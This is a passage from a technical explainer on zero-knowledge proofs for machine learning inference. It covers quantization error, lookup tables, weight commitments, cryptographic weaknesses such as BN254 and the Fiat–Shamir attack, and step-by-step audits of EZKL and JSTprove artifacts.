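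When ReLU follows a matrix product, JSTprove can skip a range check by reusing the binary digits of q′, because the top digit gives the quotient's sign. For the quotients 11 and −13 above, q′ was 267 and 243. Only 267 has a 1 in the 256s place, so ReLU keeps the 11 and replaces the −13 with 0.

### Lookup tables for softmax and similar functions

For a list of scores z₁, …, zₙ, softmax computes each probability as

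exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Most tools use lookup tables to compute softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The tool first subtracts the largest score from each score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes every input zero or negative. It then looks up each exponential in one table, adds the exponentials, looks up the reciprocal of the sum in another table, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal.

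The size of the table limits its accuracy. Yoon and colleagues used exponential tables that cover inputs from −20 to 0 in equal steps and round each input to the nearest entry. With 2^8 entries, the steps are 0.078 wide and the exponential can be off by about 4%. With 2^16 entries, the maximum error falls to about 0.015%.

Larger tables take longer to prove, but the increase is uneven. Yoon and colleagues varied the size of the tables for the exponential and for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, in GPT-2 Small. Increasing the tables from 2^8 to 2^16 entries barely changed the proving time, because other work took up most of it. Increasing them to 2^24 entries made it 2.6 times longer.

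### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. JSTprove puts each one in the circuit and rescales each product separately, with range checks on both the quotient and the remainder. This is sound, but it makes the circuit very large. Rounding down also loses half a unit per product on average, so a sum of 1,000 products comes out about 500 units too low, an error of roughly 2 at α = 256 and 0.008 at α = 2^16.

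Freivalds' algorithm checks a product without recomputing it. To test whether AB = C, pick a random vector v and check that

A(Bv) = Cv

Checking that A(Bv) equals Cv takes about three million multiplications for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. As a small example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). For v = (2, 3), Bv is (28, 38) and A(Bv) is (104, 236), which matches Cv. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cv becomes (104, 239) and the check fails.

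This error would go undetected only if the second entry of v were 0. In general, a wrong matrix passes the check for at most one in p of the possible vectors, where p is the prime. The prover must commit to all three matrices before learning v, as with the challenges in a sumcheck.

Freivalds' check covers the exact product, so the circuit still has to rescale each entry of C. In this example, it rescales a million times instead of a billion, and each entry loses less than one unit to rounding. Gold and colleagues planned to add the check to JSTprove but had not done so by October 2025. The sumcheck protocol offers a similar saving.

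### What the proof says about the original model

All of these constraints describe the quantized model. If M is the original and M_Q the quantized version, an accepted proof shows that M_Q gives the stated output for input x. It does not show that M would give the same output. Yoon and colleagues define the gap between the two as

δ = E[d(M(x), M_Q(x))]

where d is some measure of difference and E is the average over a chosen set of inputs. A small average still allows a large difference on a particular input.

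They measured this gap in nine language models, mainly using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Reducing only the weights to 8 bits raised perplexity by at most about 20%. Reducing only the activations, the values that pass between layers, to 8 bits raised it more than tenfold in most models. Most models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits to come close to their original perplexity.

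Lookup tables caused even larger errors. RMSNorm, a step that keeps activations at a steady size, requires an inverse square root. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the lookup table for this function had to cover inputs from 0 to about 65,461. With 2^16 entries, neighboring entries were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. The next table shows perplexity as a multiple of the same model's perplexity with 16-bit numbers and no lookup tables.

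| Model | All tables with 2^16 entries | Main RMSNorm tables enlarged to 2^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.001 |

A prover could make valid proofs about any of the broken models in the middle column. The same table size caused almost no loss in GPT-2, so settings that work on a small model may fail on a larger one.

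These figures come from simulations of the integer arithmetic. The simulations left some steps, including the attention scores, in floating point, the format models normally use, so a complete circuit might do somewhat worse. Perplexity can also miss changes in a model's output. With the enlarged tables, all five models tested matched their original word probabilities less closely with 12-bit weights and activations than with 16-bit ones. Llama-3.1-8B also lost noticeable accuracy on multiple-choice questions at 12 bits, while 16-bit versions kept their accuracy.

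Toolmakers publish less evidence of this kind. Chen and colleagues report that ZKTorch's quantized models match the standard accuracy figures for MLPerf, a common set of benchmark models. The JSTprove paper reports time, memory and file sizes, but not accuracy, so the tool's users need to compare accuracy themselves.

Proving the floating-point computation directly would close the gap, but it is far too slow for large models. Extrapolating from eight columns of each matrix, Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving the main matrix products for one token in one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 blocks would take about 34 hours in floating point. The integer version took 95 seconds.

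A provider can instead serve the quantized model, so that customers receive exactly what the proof covers. But large providers run floating-point models on optimized hardware and would have to give that up. Song, an independent researcher, writes in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that FlashProve, the proof system introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), also proves an integer version of the model. Song argues that the integer and floating-point models diverge on long texts. They can also choose different words when two candidates are nearly tied. An honest provider then can't prove the answer the customer received, and the failure reveals something about the hidden computation.

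Song's alternative keeps the floating-point model and checks randomly chosen pieces of its computation, allowing a small rounding error in each. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

### Rounding in certificates of model properties

A proof of inference can specify exactly which quantized model it covers. The problem is harder for certificates that a secret model has a general property such as robustness, which means that small changes to an input never change the answer. The methods behind these certificates usually treat the network as a function of real numbers. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier zero-knowledge versions overlooked rounding, which can lead them to certify a property that the network doesn't have. Fixed-point arithmetic makes this worse because it loses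 more precision.

For example, suppose the highest score a network can reach is the product from the start of this section, 1.37 × 0.62 = 0.8494, and a certificate gives 0.7 as the upper bound. At α = 16 the circuit computes the product as 0.6875 and accepts the certificate, although the bound is false.

Azkaban uses interval analysis, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each value and accounts for rounding in both. In the example, 1.37 lies between 21/16 and 22/16, and 0.62 lies between 9/16 and 10/16. Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up puts the product between 11/16 (0.6875) and 14/16 (0.875). The upper bound is above 0.7, so the circuit rejects the false certificate.

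*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a robustness system developed at about the same time as Azkaban. PANDA's proofs cover only the quantized calculation, a gap that Azkaban closes. The paper acknowledges this limit and relies on experiments to show that rounding does little harm. PANDA's results differed from those of CROWN, the ordinary certification method it follows, by at most 0.03% on image networks with ReLU and by up to 6.3% on one with tanh. On a tiny fairness model at 8 bits, the difference was 12.6%.

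PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified. But Zhong and colleagues tested only those claims, so the experiment could not have found the dangerous kind of error, in which PANDA accepts a claim that CROWN rejects. They say PANDA is faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs, but a user who needs a guarantee about the original network has reason to prefer Azkaban.

A correct bound on the real-number network may not hold for the network in use. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found the same kind of gap in certification tools that don't use cryptography. These tools bound the output that exact arithmetic would give, but the deployed network rounds in floating point, so its output can fall outside those bounds.

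## What an accepted proof establishes in theory

Let A be the quantized architecture with its rounding rules, W the weights, x the input, y the output and Com(W) the commitment to the weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement for a model with secret weights. The provider publishes Com(W) and returns a proof π with the answer, and the verifier runs

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)

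If the verifier accepts the proof, the prover knows weights W that open the commitment and make A output y on input x. The chance that this is false is negligible, provided the assumptions behind the proof system hold and the tool has no bugs.

### Why the prover has to know the weights

Gong and colleagues phrase the claim slightly differently, saying that the verifier accepts exactly when such weights exist. That claim would be very weak if the commitment were short. A model with a million 8-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, but a 256-bit hash has only 2^256 possible values. On average, 2^7,999,744 settings share each hash, and some of them probably produce whatever answer the provider wants. Matching weights would therefore exist for almost any y, although nobody could find them.

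This is why knowledge soundness matters. Formally, it requires an extractor, a procedure that can run a successful prover repeatedly with different challenges and recover W from the replies. Nobody runs the extractor in practice. The security proof uses it to show that a prover without W could not have succeeded.

The commitment also has to be binding, meaning nobody can find two different sets of weights that open it. If a provider sends a thousand valid proofs with the same Com(W), they are all about the same weights.

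Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the statement must also include the seed that fixes these choices. Gong and colleagues assume a public, committed seed. A provider who could pick the seed after reading the prompt could generate many answers, keep the most convenient one and produce a valid proof for it.

### How the claim changes when more is private

| Hidden from the verifier | What an accepted proof establishes |
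|---|---|
| Nothing | The model with these weights gives y on x |
| Weights, with a commitment | The committed model gives y on x |
| Weights, without a commitment | Some weights known to the prover give y on x |
| Weights and input, with a commitment only to the weights | The committed model gives y on some input known to the prover |
| Weights and input, with commitments to both | The committed model gives y on the committed input |
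| Weights and output, with commitments to both | The committed output is what the committed model gives on x |

Suppose a loan applicant runs a lender's public scoring model and keeps their financial data private. Without a commitment to that data, a valid proof of "approved" shows only that the applicant found some numbers for which the model outputs "approved". If the proof also contains a hash signed by the applicant's bank, the lender knows that the numbers came from the bank.

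Hiding the output is useful when the prover wants to reveal only a fact about it, such as that a score exceeds a threshold. The architecture is harder to hide because the tool builds the circuit from it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that their proofs reveal the general type of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can produce without interacting with a verifier.) They suggest that future systems could hide details such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger.

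### What the claim leaves out

Even with every commitment in place, several things that a customer may care about are not part of the statement:

- The weights may not be the advertised or audited ones. A provider can retrain an audited model to remove its safety training and commit to the result. The architecture is unchanged, so every proof passes.
- The input may not be authentic. An insurer's model can correctly process a doctored photo of a damaged car.
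- The answer may be false or unsafe. If a medical model recommends a dangerous dose, the proof confirms only that the model recommended it.
- The training may not have been as described. A developer who promised to use only licensed books can train on pirated ones, and the finished weights will work in the proof just as well.
- The provider may have spent less computation than the model's declared size suggests, as Gong and colleagues show.

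The main remedy is to tie the commitment to something outside the proof. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, quantize it with the same settings and recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, an auditor with access to them can compute the commitment and sign a statement listing it with the audit results. Customers check the signature once, then compare the commitment in each proof with the one in the statement. They have to trust the auditor, but no longer have to trust the provider to keep serving the audited model.

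The auditor should test the quantized model, not the original. Customers should also get the commitment from a public place, because a provider who sends it privately could give each customer a different commitment and serve each a different model.

Some of the other gaps have similar remedies. A signed hash can authenticate a photo, as it did the bank's data, and a separate proof of training could produce the same Com(W). To verify the amount of computation, Gong and colleagues suggest hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what it ran. A commitment can't guarantee that an answer is true or safe, but a provider can prove how the committed model performed on a test.

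### Proofs of benchmark results

South and colleagues built this kind of proof in 2024 using EZKL. They wanted to prevent a developer from publishing good safety results for one model and then serving another. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer compiles the model and creates the keys.
2. The developer runs the model on a test set and makes a proof for each item. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights.
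3. The developer publishes the proofs, or a single proof that combines them, as evidence for the score.
4. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

The simplest way to publish the results is to bundle the individual proofs. For a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the bundle is less than 100 MB. Anyone can use it to recalculate the accuracy or look for problems that the developer didn't report, such as more errors on one group of people. But the bundle reveals the outputs, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. A custom circuit can hide the outputs and reveal only the final score. Someone then has to audit the code that calculates the score, and outsiders can no longer look for other problems.

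Proving time was the main obstacle. Proving one output took 3.1 seconds for an image network with about 20,000 parameters, but 2,781 seconds for a small language model with 250,000. Each token from the language model needs its own proof, so proving 1,000 tokens one after another would take about a month. South and colleagues therefore proposed "predict, then prove", in which the provider answers immediately, saves the witness, and makes the proof later or only if challenged.

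A successful challenge shows that the provider has a model that gives y on x, not that this model produced the original answer. South and colleagues call this a very slight weakening, but its importance depends on the task. Suppose a provider secretly serves a cheaper classifier that agrees with the committed one on 95% of inputs. A random challenge has a 5% chance of exposing the substitution, and 60 challenges would miss it about 5% of the time. Substitution is easier to catch with long texts, because two models rarely generate identical ones. However, the quantization errors described earlier can make an honest provider fail a challenge, and tolerating them makes substitution harder to detect.

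The customer also needs a reason to pay for challenges. South and colleagues propose a reward of c/p when the provider fails a challenge, where c is the cost of the challenge. They define p as the probability of an audit, but the reward covers the customer's costs only if p is the chance that a challenge exposes the provider. In the classifier example, that chance is 5%, so a $10 challenge would need a $200 reward.

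A verified score does not show that the benchmark was a good test. A developer can train a model to do well on a public benchmark and then serve that same model. South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep a test set private and publish only its hash, which would show that two models were evaluated on the same data.

Later work has made the method more practical. Gong and colleagues cite a time of about 25 seconds for zkGPT to prove an inference by GPT-2, which has roughly 500 times as many parameters as the small language model above. They also describe language model services in which the provider answers first and proves only those answers someone selects for audit, much as South and colleagues proposed. The robustness certificates from Azkaban and PANDA cover every small change to an input, whereas test scores cover only a list of examples.

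### Elliptic curves and trusted setup

All of these guarantees depend on soundness, which depends on assumptions that vary between tools. EZKL's commitment scheme, KZG, relies on an elliptic curve. Adding τ copies of a point G on the curve gives τG, and finding τ from G and τG, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is assumed to be infeasible.

The trusted setup picks a secret τ and publishes G, τG, τ²G and so on. The commitment to a polynomial p is p(τ)G, which the prover can compute from the published points without knowing τ. To show that p(z) = v, the prover sends wG, and the verifier uses the curve to check that

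p(τ) − v = w(τ − z)

Take p(X) = 3X + 2 modulo 13, with τ = 5, so that p(τ) = 4. At z = 1 the true value is 5. Since 3X + 2 − 5 = 3(X − 1), the honest prover uses w = 3, and both sides of the verifier's check, 4w and 4 − 5, equal 12. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the value is 7. The honest method fails because 3X + 2 − 7 is not a multiple of X − 1. But a dishonest prover who knows that τ = 5 can solve 4w = 4 − 7 directly. The verifier then accepts the false value with w = 9, because 36 and −3 both leave the remainder 10 when divided by 13.

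According to South and colleagues, EZKL takes its parameters from the Perpetual Powers of Tau, an ongoing ceremony with many contributors, to keep τ secret.

A ceremony doesn't help if someone can calculate τ from the published points. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy applications is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). 채 (2026) identifies the system as the elliptic curve BN254 in the Korean news report *이더리움재단 “BN254 안전하지 않다”…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고*.

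EZKL uses the BN254 curve. If the attack can solve the discrete logarithm problem on this curve, anyone able to run the attack can find τ and forge an EZKL proof of any output. An old proof would still be good evidence if a reliable timestamp showed that it predates the attack. New proofs would need a different curve or commitment scheme, with new keys and verifiers. Other tools based on KZG, such as ZKTorch, may also be affected, depending on which curve the version uses. The attack doesn't affect hash-based systems such as Sable.

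### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

The usual security proof for the Fiat–Shamir transform models the hash function that produces the challenges as a perfectly random function, but a real hash function is a short public program. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, observe that nearly all SNARK-based systems rely on the assumption that this difference does not undermine security.

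Cryptographers have known of counterexamples for decades, though the early ones were artificial. The 2025 construction by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov works against systems based on GKR, the protocol behind JSTprove and zkPyTorch. It uses a circuit that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash.

Arnon and Yogev illustrate the idea with a toy protocol. The verifier accepts if the circuit produces either the claimed output or the random challenge. The second condition is harmless with a live verifier, because the prover has to choose the circuit before seeing the challenge. After the transform, the challenge is a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so a cheating prover can submit a circuit that computes this hash and outputs it. GKR has no such condition, but the real attack also depends on a circuit that can compute its own challenges.

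The blog post *How to prove false statements?* calls the attack real, "albeit wildly contrived". In zkML, the verifier knows the model's architecture and can compile the circuit independently, so a prover would struggle to substitute a malicious one. Khovratovich and colleagues suggested banning circuits that can compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider such a ban highly impractical for general-purpose systems, since hash functions are simple and the circuits are large. A compiler that accepts only standard neural network layers comes closer to this ban, but a large enough network with specially chosen weights can still imitate any logic circuit, including a hash.

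Arnon and Yogev propose making the challenge slower to compute. The prover hashes its messages to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the messages with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, so the circuit can't predict the challenge, but the verifier can check the solution quickly. Their security proof assumes an idealized model and covers only protocols with three messages, while GKR has many rounds. In the more theoretical *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries*, Chen, Chen and colleagues study hash functions that would be secure against attackers who can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.

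### Hash-based proofs and the proximity-gap conjectures

The verifier in a hash-based system tests the prover's encoding of the data at random positions, and the number of positions it needs depends on the code. Call the fraction of the encoding that is original data ρ, so that ρ = 1/2 means the encoding is twice as long as the data. If a false encoding differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of its positions, then t random queries all miss the differences with probability at most

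(1 − δ)^t

A system that can safely assume a larger δ needs fewer queries and has smaller proofs. Mathematicians have proved the test secure for δ up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ. Many developers assumed it was also secure almost up to 1 − ρ, an assumption known as the proximity-gap conjecture. For ρ = 1/2, the proven limit is about 0.29 and the conjectured one is 0.5. In this simplified calculation, a cheating prover has a 2^−50 chance of passing 100 queries under the proven limit and a 2^−100 chance under the conjectured one. Reaching 2^−100 under the proven limit would take 200 queries.

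*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the conjecture, and other researchers published similar results within days. Some values of δ between the two limits are now known to be unsafe, and the rest remain uncertain. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to the nearest values that may still be safe makes proofs at most 2–3% larger, while moving to proven values doubles their size. Neither change has much effect on proving time.

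Systems that keep their old settings may be weaker than advertised. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warns that 100 bits of security might really be 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. Kadianakis also announced the Ethereum Foundation's response for zkEVMs, which prove that Ethereum blocks are correct. A shared tool, soundcalc, estimates each system's security from the latest proven bounds. The targets were 100 provable bits with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. The second target is especially demanding because extra security normally makes proofs larger. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, February 2026) added detailed requirements for the documents in which teams describe their designs.

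These deadlines don't apply to zkML tools, though hash-based ones have the same problem. A fair comparison of hash-based tools has to include how many bits of security are proven, because a tool that relies on the conjecture can produce smaller proofs.

The Ethereum Foundation also offers a Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) describes these questions in detail. In August 2026 the Foundation opened a public challenge in which AI agents try to raise the proven security of one such code to 128 bits, and a computer checks every proof. According to the Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), deployed systems still had to assume the conjectures were true to reach their full 128 bits of security.

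Part of the shortfall may be avoidable. Many systems test several encodings at once by combining them with random multipliers. With the standard method, the proven chance of error is about n/q, where n is the length of the encoding and q is the number of possible multipliers. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) describes another method that lowers this to about 1/q. For an encoding with about a million entries, that recovers 20 bits of proven security in this part of the proof.

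## The files a tool produces and what an auditor can do with them

A valid proof applies to only one circuit, so an auditor still has to establish that this circuit came from the right model. The evidence is in the other files, or artifacts, that the tool produces. The table lists these artifacts, with some file names from JSTprove and EZKL.

| Artifact | Who should hold it | Secret? | What an auditor can check with it |
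|---|---|---|---|
| Source model (`network.onnx` in EZKL) | Developer, and an auditor under a confidentiality agreement | If the weights are | Whether the circuit came from this model |
| Quantized model (a separate ONNX file in JSTprove 1.3.0) | Same as the source model | If the weights are | Whether the model gives exactly the stated output |
| Settings (`settings.json` in EZKL) | Everyone | No | The numeric scales and privacy choices |
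| Circuit (`circuit.txt` or `circuit.msgpack` in JSTprove, `network.ezkl` in EZKL) | Developer, prover and auditor | If it contains secret weights | Whether it matches a rebuilt circuit |
| Setup file (`kzg.srs` in EZKL) | Everyone | No, but nobody may know the number used to make it | Whether it came from a public ceremony |
| Proving key (`pk.key` in EZKL) | Prover | If it contains secret weights | Whether it matches a rebuilt key |
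| Verification key (`vk.key` in EZKL) | Everyone | No | Whether a proof is valid for this circuit |
| Weight commitment | Everyone, from a public source | No | Whether a proof is about the audited weights |
| Witness (`witness.bin` or `witness.msgpack` in JSTprove, `witness.json` in EZKL) | Prover only | Yes, because it contains the private input | Why a run failed |
| Proof | Anyone who needs convincing | No, if the system is zero-knowledge | Whether the model gives the stated output |
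| Circuit documentation | Everyone | No | Whether the constraints rule out wrong values |

EZKL's witness file can expose the input, and it also records every layer's output, so someone who collects enough of these files can calculate the weights of many layers.

The circuit file may be just as sensitive. EZKL's `gen-witness` command runs the model from the compiled circuit and the input data, so the compiled circuit must contain the weights. This does no harm in EZKL, because its *Verify* page doesn't list the compiled circuit among the files a verifier needs.

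In JSTprove 2.12.1, the witness command also takes only the circuit and the input, so the circuit file presumably contains the weights there too. But the verify command needs both the circuit and the witness, so a verifier who follows Gold and colleagues' instructions would apparently receive the weights along with the private input.

As documented, JSTprove suits audits in which the auditor may see everything. Inference Labs describes a different kind of audit in its documentation, in which the auditor receives the input, the output, a hash of the model and the proof, but never sees the weights. JSTprove's quickstart doesn't include a step that creates such a hash.

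### File sizes in JSTprove

Gold and colleagues measured the files for two series of small image networks with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. In one series, they increased the number of these layers from 1 to 16 and kept the images 56 pixels wide. In the other, they varied the image size and kept five convolutional layers.

| Network | Weights | Circuit | Witness | Proof |
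|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer, 56 pixels | 1,607,642 | 872 MB | 256 MB | 0.218 MB |
| 2 convolutional layers, 56 pixels | 405,738 | 1,075 MB | 256 MB | 0.218 MB |
| 16 convolutional layers, 56 pixels | 438,218 | 1,725 MB | 256 MB | 0.219 MB |
| 5 convolutional layers, 28 pixels | 213,402 | 308 MB | 64 MB | 0.115 MB |
| 5 convolutional layers, 84 pixels | 1,819,034 | 2,782 MB | 513 MB | 0.297 MB |

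The 16-layer network would take up less than 2 MB as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so its circuit is about a thousand times larger than the model. The number of weights does not predict circuit size well. The two-layer network has a quarter as many weights as the one-layer network, because it shrinks the image further before the final layers, but its circuit is 23% larger. A convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image, and every use adds constraints. Beyond two layers, each extra convolution added 2,320 weights and about 46 MB of circuit.

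Witness sizes increase in steps because the prover reserves space in fixed amounts. The proof hardly grows. But running JSTprove's verify command on the 16-layer network also requires the circuit and the witness, so checking a 0.22 MB proof takes almost 2 GB of files.

### JSTprove's Blueprints

A circuit of this size is too large to review line by line, so an auditor has to study the code that generates the constraints, and the reasoning behind that code, to find out whether the constraints are sufficient. Inference Labs publishes some of that reasoning for JSTprove in *zkml-blueprints*, a repository of circuit designs with mathematical derivations.

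In June 2025 the repository contained six PDFs. According to Inference Labs' file list, they covered range checks, ReLU, maximum and minimum, square roots, and several ways to check matrix products, including Freivalds' algorithm. In October 2025, Gold and colleagues wrote that the Blueprints also had proofs, pseudocode and code for convolution and max pooling. But the folders for those two operations held only placeholders in June, and Inference Labs still listed both as "coming soon" in January 2026. JSTprove's benchmark networks use both operations, so an auditor of those networks would have had to work out part of the argument from the code.

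The derivations are still useful as a checklist. For its range checks, JSTprove extracts binary digits with ECC functions whose names begin with `unconstrained_`. These functions compute values without adding constraints, so a dishonest prover can substitute other values unless other constraints prevent it. The derivation shows which constraints are needed, here the digit equations described earlier. A reviewer can search the code for each `unconstrained_` call and check that the necessary constraints are present. The reviewer should repeat this for each new version, because the code can change without a matching update to the documents.

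### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a lender uses EZKL to prove the scores from a secret credit model. The lender has published a hash of the approved weights and set up the circuit so that each proof contains the applicant's data, the score and the hash of the weights. An auditor who has permission to see the model wants to confirm one applicant's score.

1. Pin the tool version. The auditor installs the same version of EZKL that the lender used, and compares the hash of the download with the published one if there is one. A different version might turn the same model into different constraints.
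2. Recompile the model. The auditor runs `compile-circuit` on the lender's ONNX file with the lender's settings. Calibrating again could select other scales and give a different circuit. The auditor also reads the settings to make sure that the weights are hashed, not merely private.
3. Compare fingerprints. The auditor runs `setup` with parameters from a public ceremony, hashes the new verification key and compares the result with the hash of the lender's key. A match shows that the lender's key belongs to this architecture and these settings. It doesn't identify the weights, because a circuit with hashed weights has the same key for any weights. If the weights were fixed, the key would cover them too.
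4. Check the commitment. The auditor computes the hash of the quantized weights and compares it with the published hash and the one in the proof file.
5. Verify the proof. The auditor runs `verify` with the rebuilt key, and EZKL returns true or false. Using the lender's key without comparing it first would be a mistake, because a proof about some other circuit passes with that circuit's key.
6. Confirm the input and output. The auditor converts the public values in the proof back to ordinary numbers and compares them with the applicant's file and the score the lender reported. Without this comparison, a valid proof about a different applicant would pass.

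The applicant can't rebuild the circuit without the model, but can use the auditor's verification key and the published hash to verify the proof, compare the hashes, and confirm that the data and score are right.

Hashes also help people confirm that they have checked the same claim. zkVerify's *EZKL Verifier* page describes a service that identifies each EZKL proof by a hash of the verification key, a hash of the public values and a fixed label for EZKL. If two records match, they refer to the same circuit and public values.

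### Missing files and unpredictable compilation

Losing one file can weaken the whole audit, even if the proof itself is valid.

| Missing item | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| Tool version | A mismatch between circuits could come from a software update or from tampering |
| Source model | The auditor can verify the proof but can't tell what the circuit computes |
| Settings | The auditor has to guess the scales, and EZKL can't verify the proof |
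| Verification key | The auditor has to rebuild it from the model and the settings |
| Published weight commitment | The proof covers weights that the prover chose, which may not be the approved ones |
| Witness | No effect in EZKL; JSTprove's documented verify command can't run |
| Independent record of the input | The prover may have used made-up data |

Comparing hashes works only if compilation is deterministic, meaning that the same model, settings and tool always produce the same file. If a compiler wrote the constraints in a different order each time, two circuits could perform the same computation but have different hashes. The auditor couldn't tell whether the hashes differed because of the ordering or because the model had changed.

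The documentation for EZKL and JSTprove does not guarantee that repeated runs will produce identical files. Gold and colleagues list "explicit & reproducible" among JSTprove's design principles, but they mean that the user specifies every file path and the tool doesn't search for files. JSTprove pins the version of the Rust compiler used to build it, and its download page lists a SHA-256 hash for each package. These measures help an auditor get the same tool, but the tool could still write a different circuit when run again.

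Older versions of JSTprove were harder to pin. Gold and colleagues told developers who built version 1.3.0 themselves to download Expander, the prover, separately and without specifying a version. Two developers with the same version of JSTprove could therefore have had different versions of the prover.

Circuitscan, a service for circuits written in the specialist language Circom, has better support for rebuilding. Users specify the exact versions of the compiler and the proof library, as shown in Circuitscan's *Circom Compilation Pipeline*. *Circom Build Zip* describes a download that contains the compiled circuit, the keys, the verifier contract and everything needed to recompile the circuit. Anyone can use these files to check what the service displays. A similar package for a machine learning circuit could leave out secret weights if the circuit took them as hashed inputs.

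An auditor with access to the model can also avoid the comparison by compiling the circuit, creating the keys and giving the lender the files needed for proving. The auditor then accepts only proofs that pass with the auditor's own verification key. This works even if no two compilations match, but it can't validate proofs that the lender made earlier with other keys.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and rechecking

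"Reproducible" can refer to three different tests of the same result:

- Rerunning the model means giving it the same input again and comparing the outputs. This requires the weights and the input, and an exact comparison needs the quantized model.
- Rebuilding the circuit means compiling the model again and comparing the files. This requires the model, the settings and the tool version, but no customer data.
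- Rechecking the proof means running the verifier again. In EZKL this requires neither the weights nor the witness.

Passing one test doesn't imply passing another. A proof may pass when rechecked even though nobody can rebuild its circuit. It is then sound evidence about an unknown computation. A model may also rerun successfully in Python even though the proof is about different weights.

A result can pass all three and still come from an under-constrained circuit if the compiler leaves out the same range check each time. To find such a gap, an auditor has to review the circuit's design.

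Rechecking also depends on having software that can read the old files. JSTprove's file format has already changed once, so an auditor who stores a proof for several years should store the verifier with it.

### A framework for compliance audits

Regulations such as the EU's AI Act require companies to document high-risk systems, but companies may not want to hand over their models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that makes proofs a routine part of developing and auditing a model. In its example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model.

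The audit begins with a written record called a Traceability Specification. It states the purpose of the audit, which model and which stage of its life are under audit, and the chosen proof system. It also lists the proof system's properties, such as whether it needs a trusted setup, and gives the company's reasons for accepting any weaknesses. An auditor can see years later why the company chose that system.

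During setup, the framework arranges the compiled circuit, the quantized weights and any lookup tables in a standard way, then computes a hash of them, H(M). The standard arrangement ensures that the same files always give the same hash. Every proof includes H(M) as a public value. If the bank recompiles or recalibrates the model, H(M) changes, and the earlier proofs remain evidence about the old version but don't apply to the new one.

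The framework also restricts inputs to an approved set. The approved inputs go into a tree of hashes, and each proof shows that its input belongs to the tree. In the credit example, these inputs are a test set that the regulator has validated, so the proofs cover the test cases and not real applicants. Scaramuzza and colleagues call the extra computation negligible but don't report a measurement of it.

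The auditor receives the proof, the verification key, H(M) and the root of the tree. These may not be enough to identify the model, because a public value restricts the prover only if the circuit's constraints use it, and a circuit can't practically contain the hash of its own compiled file. Someone with access to the bundle should therefore rebuild the verification key, as in the EZKL audit above, and check that it corresponds to H(M).

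The proofs also don't show which model the bank runs in production. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with hardware attestation, signed logs of which files the service loads, or a chain of hashes over every input and output. Inference Labs claims that zkML closes this gap. That is true if every answer comes with a proof that the customer checks, but occasional audits leave the unaudited answers unproven.

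### What Scaramuzza and colleagues measured

Scaramuzza and colleagues built software that takes each audit through setup, key exchange, proof and verification, and checks at every step that the necessary files exist. They connected it to EZKL and to snarkjs, a tool that uses Groth16, and measured how much time the coordination adds on a desktop-class Apple machine.

| Model | Tool | Proving | Verifying | Share of total time spent on coordination |
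|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 110 weights | EZKL | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 37.8% |
| Logistic regression, 110 weights | snarkjs | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 32.6% |
| Small credit network, 7,800 weights | EZKL | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 29.1% |

The coordination takes about half a second per audit, a large share of the total time only because these models are so small. The similar results for two very different tools suggest that the software can support other back ends with a similar delay.

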